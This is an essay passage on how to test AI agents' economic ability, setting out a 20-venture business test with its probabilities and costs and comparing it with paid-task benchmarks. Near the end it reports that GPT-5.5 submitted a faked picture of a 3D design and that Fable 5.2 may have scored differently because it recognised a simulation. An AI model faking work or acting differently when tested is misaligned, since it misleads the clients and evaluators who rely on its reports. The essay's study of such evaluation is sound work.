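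Mathematics suits AI better than shopkeeping does. A proof found on the thousandth attempt is as good as one found on the first, so the selection effect that makes a single profitable venture hard to interpret does no harm here. Both companies' proofs also came with versions that the program Lean can check. A shopkeeper gets only one first month, learns weeks later whether an order was sensible, and may never find out why a customer didn't come back. We therefore can't conclude from the café's losses that AI has little capability, or from the proofs that an AI could run the café.

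### A test with 20 ventures

A test that met these conditions might have the following rules.

1. One AI system runs 20 ventures in unrelated markets, such as garden tools, bookkeeping for dentists and Spanish lessons. Each has separate accounts and customers, and no venture may lend to or advertise another.
2. An outside body registers all 20 before they open, along with the model, the starting money and the profit each must reach. Every venture counts.
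3. Each venture starts with $250,000 and pays for everything it uses, including the AI model, wages, advertising and anything that its backers would otherwise supply free.
4. People may sign documents, do physical work that the agent assigns and stop illegal or dangerous actions. A log records their hours and decisions. If a person chooses a venture's product, prices, suppliers or staff, that venture cannot pass.
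5. Independent accountants audit the profit over two years. The business must still have paying customers in the final month.
6. A reviewer checks for illegal conduct, and a serious breach fails the venture.
7. In each market, a human team starts a similar business in the same month with the same money.
8. The agent passes the whole test if at least six ventures reach their target.

The last rule sets the bar at six because one success would prove very little. Suppose the targets are such that a venture run without skill has a 10% chance of passing by luck. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one pass is about 88%. The chance of exactly k passes is

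C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k ventures out of 20. Adding this up from six to 20 gives about 1.1%. The same formula gives the chances for agents with real ability:

| Passes required out of 20 | No skill (10% per venture) | Some skill (30% per venture) | High skill (50% per venture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 4 | 13% | 89% | 99.9% |
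| 6 | 1.1% | 58% | 98% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 23% | 87% |

Requiring six passes nearly always admits a highly skilled agent and excludes an unskilled one. But an agent with some skill, three times as likely to succeed as an unskilled one, would fail the test 42% of the time. A tester more concerned about rejecting a capable agent than about accepting an unskilled one could require four passes instead.

In the earlier example about Suleyman's test, only about 21% of the agents that passed were capable. If the same agents each ran 20 ventures and had to succeed in at least six to pass, about 82% of those that passed would be capable.

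The 1.1% figure assumes that the ventures' outcomes are independent. Suppose instead that all 20 sell the same kind of thing, and that a craze for it occurs one time in five. An unskilled seller passes half the time during a craze and never otherwise. Each venture still has a 10% chance of passing, but the chance that six or more pass rises to about 20%. Most tokens tied to AI agents peaked within the same few weeks, so a test of 20 such tokens would have been close to a single trial.

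The ventures are not allowed to share money or customers, because early success in one could help the next. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) starts from the fact that success tends to make further success more likely. An agent that had one lucky success and spent the proceeds on advertising the other 19 ventures might pass six times because of it.

Counting passes also works better than adding up profits. Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* reports that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total market value. With results this uneven, one enormous success could produce a high total despite 19 failures.

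A longer test would also not be a substitute for testing more ventures. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that the average skill of those who survive repeated selection may rise at first and then fall. This can happen when luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme, because the last survivors are then mostly the luckiest. For example, an online shop may stay high in search results for ten years because of one early mention.

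### What the test would cost and still miss

The 10% is the least certain number in the design. The organisers would have to estimate it from the records of similar small businesses, and good records of failed shops are scarce. If unskilled ventures passed 20% of the time, the chance of six or more lucky passes would be about 20% rather than 1.1%. The human teams would offer a partial check, since a target that nearly all of them reached would be too low.

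The comparison with human teams would be rough, though, because twenty pairs can reveal a large difference in ability but not a modest one. If the humans and the agent were equally good, a gap at least as large as ten passes to four would still occur roughly one time in ten. The choice of humans also matters, because experienced founders would set a much higher standard than people who had never run a business.

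Money is a more immediate obstacle. At Andon Market's rate of $6,500 a month, the AI bill alone would be $156,000 per venture over two years, so starting with $100,000 would not be enough. Forty ventures with $250,000 each need $10 million. If each venture has one audit a year at $15,000, audits add $1.2 million. The reviewers and log keepers also need to be paid. Successful ventures would return some of the money, but few academic groups could risk that much. The AI companies could, but they would be testing their own products.

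The test is also slow. Results published in December 2026 would describe ventures that opened in December 2024, before Andon Labs had published its first vending simulation. If the organisers kept the original model throughout, they would learn a lot about it, but it would no longer be in use. Replacing it every few months would avoid that problem but make it impossible to say which model had earned the profit. Replacing the model is probably better for an owner who wants to know whether an AI company's service works, and keeping it is probably better for a researcher comparing models.

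If several companies with unskilled agents took the test, there would again be a selection effect, this time among companies. With ten such companies, the chance that at least one gets six passes is about 11%. The registry would have to list every entrant, including those that gave up.

Two years is still short for long bets such as Huang's on CUDA, and a manager facing an audit after 24 months would have a strong reason to avoid them. Requiring customers in the final month prevents an agent from closing the business and keeping the cash, but the agent can still neglect the product in the last six months.

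An agent that passed would have shown that it could start and run several kinds of small business, a broader achievement than success at online retail, which Morris and colleagues considered too narrow to establish much generality. But passing would not directly show whether the agent could nurse a patient, teach a child to read or design an experiment. The test would also measure the ten faculties in Google DeepMind's taxonomy only in combination, so a failure in 15 markets would not show which faculty was weak. Profits would also exclude any benefit that competition had passed on to customers.

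### Testing many paid tasks instead

A cheaper way to measure economically useful ability is to give an AI hundreds of separate pieces of paid work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

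Other experts in the same occupation score a model by comparing its work with a human professional's, without being told which is which. The original study used 220 of the tasks, and each comparison took the experts over an hour. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human work 47.6% of the time. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

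Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used longer and more varied work. They bought or commissioned 240 projects, most of them work that freelancers had already done for clients, in 23 categories including architecture, animation and game development. On average, the projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators compare each AI submission with the human original and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of submissions accepted.

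In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of the total $143,991, about 1.2%, so Manus had mostly succeeded at cheaper projects. Many of the agents' failures were basic, such as delivering corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The best score then rose quickly. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report from July, gives 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 16.1% for Fable 5, the latter on only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation. The Center for AI Safety reports 15.8% for the same model, which is 38 of all 240 projects. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 with a score of 41.3% and reported about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 13 months, the best agent went from six acceptable projects to about 99.

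Some of the earlier rise came from the set-up around the model. For the July results, a second agent played a demanding client, opened the files and sent faulty work back. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models could spend up to $50. The automation rate therefore measures a whole system and its budget. The progress is still real, since a customer can use the same set-up.

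GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. On average, a GDPval task takes a person about a quarter as long as an Index task, and the Index includes much more audio, video and three-dimensional design. The same model can therefore look almost as good as a professional or almost useless, depending on which paid work the testers choose. This is a reason to be careful with any one percentage, and even more careful with the result of a single business.

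The scoring matters too. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but ranks models by comparing them with one another, so its ratings don't measure how often a model would beat a person. In late 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. The usual formula for such ratings implies that Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model.

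### What tasks and ventures each reveal

Paid tasks measure an agent's success rate far more precisely than ventures do. If an agent completes 99 of 240 projects, its true rate is probably between about 35% and 48%, whereas eight successes in 20 ventures give a range of about 19% to 64%. The tasks are also much cheaper. Three evaluators per project, at about 11 minutes each, would take around 137 hours to judge all 240, and Fable 5's budget limit would have capped its bill at $36,000. A tester could repeat the test for every new model, and the result would not depend on the weather, the rent or whether a celebrity had mentioned the product.

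Failures on tasks are also easier to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the rejected work and found poor quality in 45.6% of submissions and missing parts in 35.7%, which are problems a developer can act on. Andon Market's accounts show a loss, but separating the effects of Luna's choices, the rent and the location would require a second shop.

But the testers have to leave out work they cannot judge from a finished file. The Remote Labor Index has no projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. It also leaves out search engine optimisation, because its effect on a website's traffic takes time to appear. Much of a founder's work, such as changing a price, apologising to an angry customer or deciding to hire someone, can also be judged only by what happens afterwards.

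GDPval has a similar gap. Patwardhan and colleagues put everything the model needs into the request, but they note that working out "what to work on" often takes effort in real life. When they gave models less context, performance fell. Luna always had tasks it could do, but had trouble recognizing which ones mattered, such as enforcing its own attendance policy.

The research group Epoch AI has tried something in between by testing models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. These tasks require a model to gather context for itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two in its title. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee,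 although Fable 5.2 had the best published score on the Remote Labor Index at the time.

Fable 5.2, the leading model at freelance projects, came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business. This may be partly because it recognised the simulation, but the gap still suggests that neither kind of test can replace the other.

Paid tasks do not avoid misconduct or weak grading either. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of its design, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges, which overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold, according to 新智元. A customer who had paid for the design would have discovered the fake when the factory tried to make the product. A venture has many such customers, and they keep checking the work long after evaluators would have finished.
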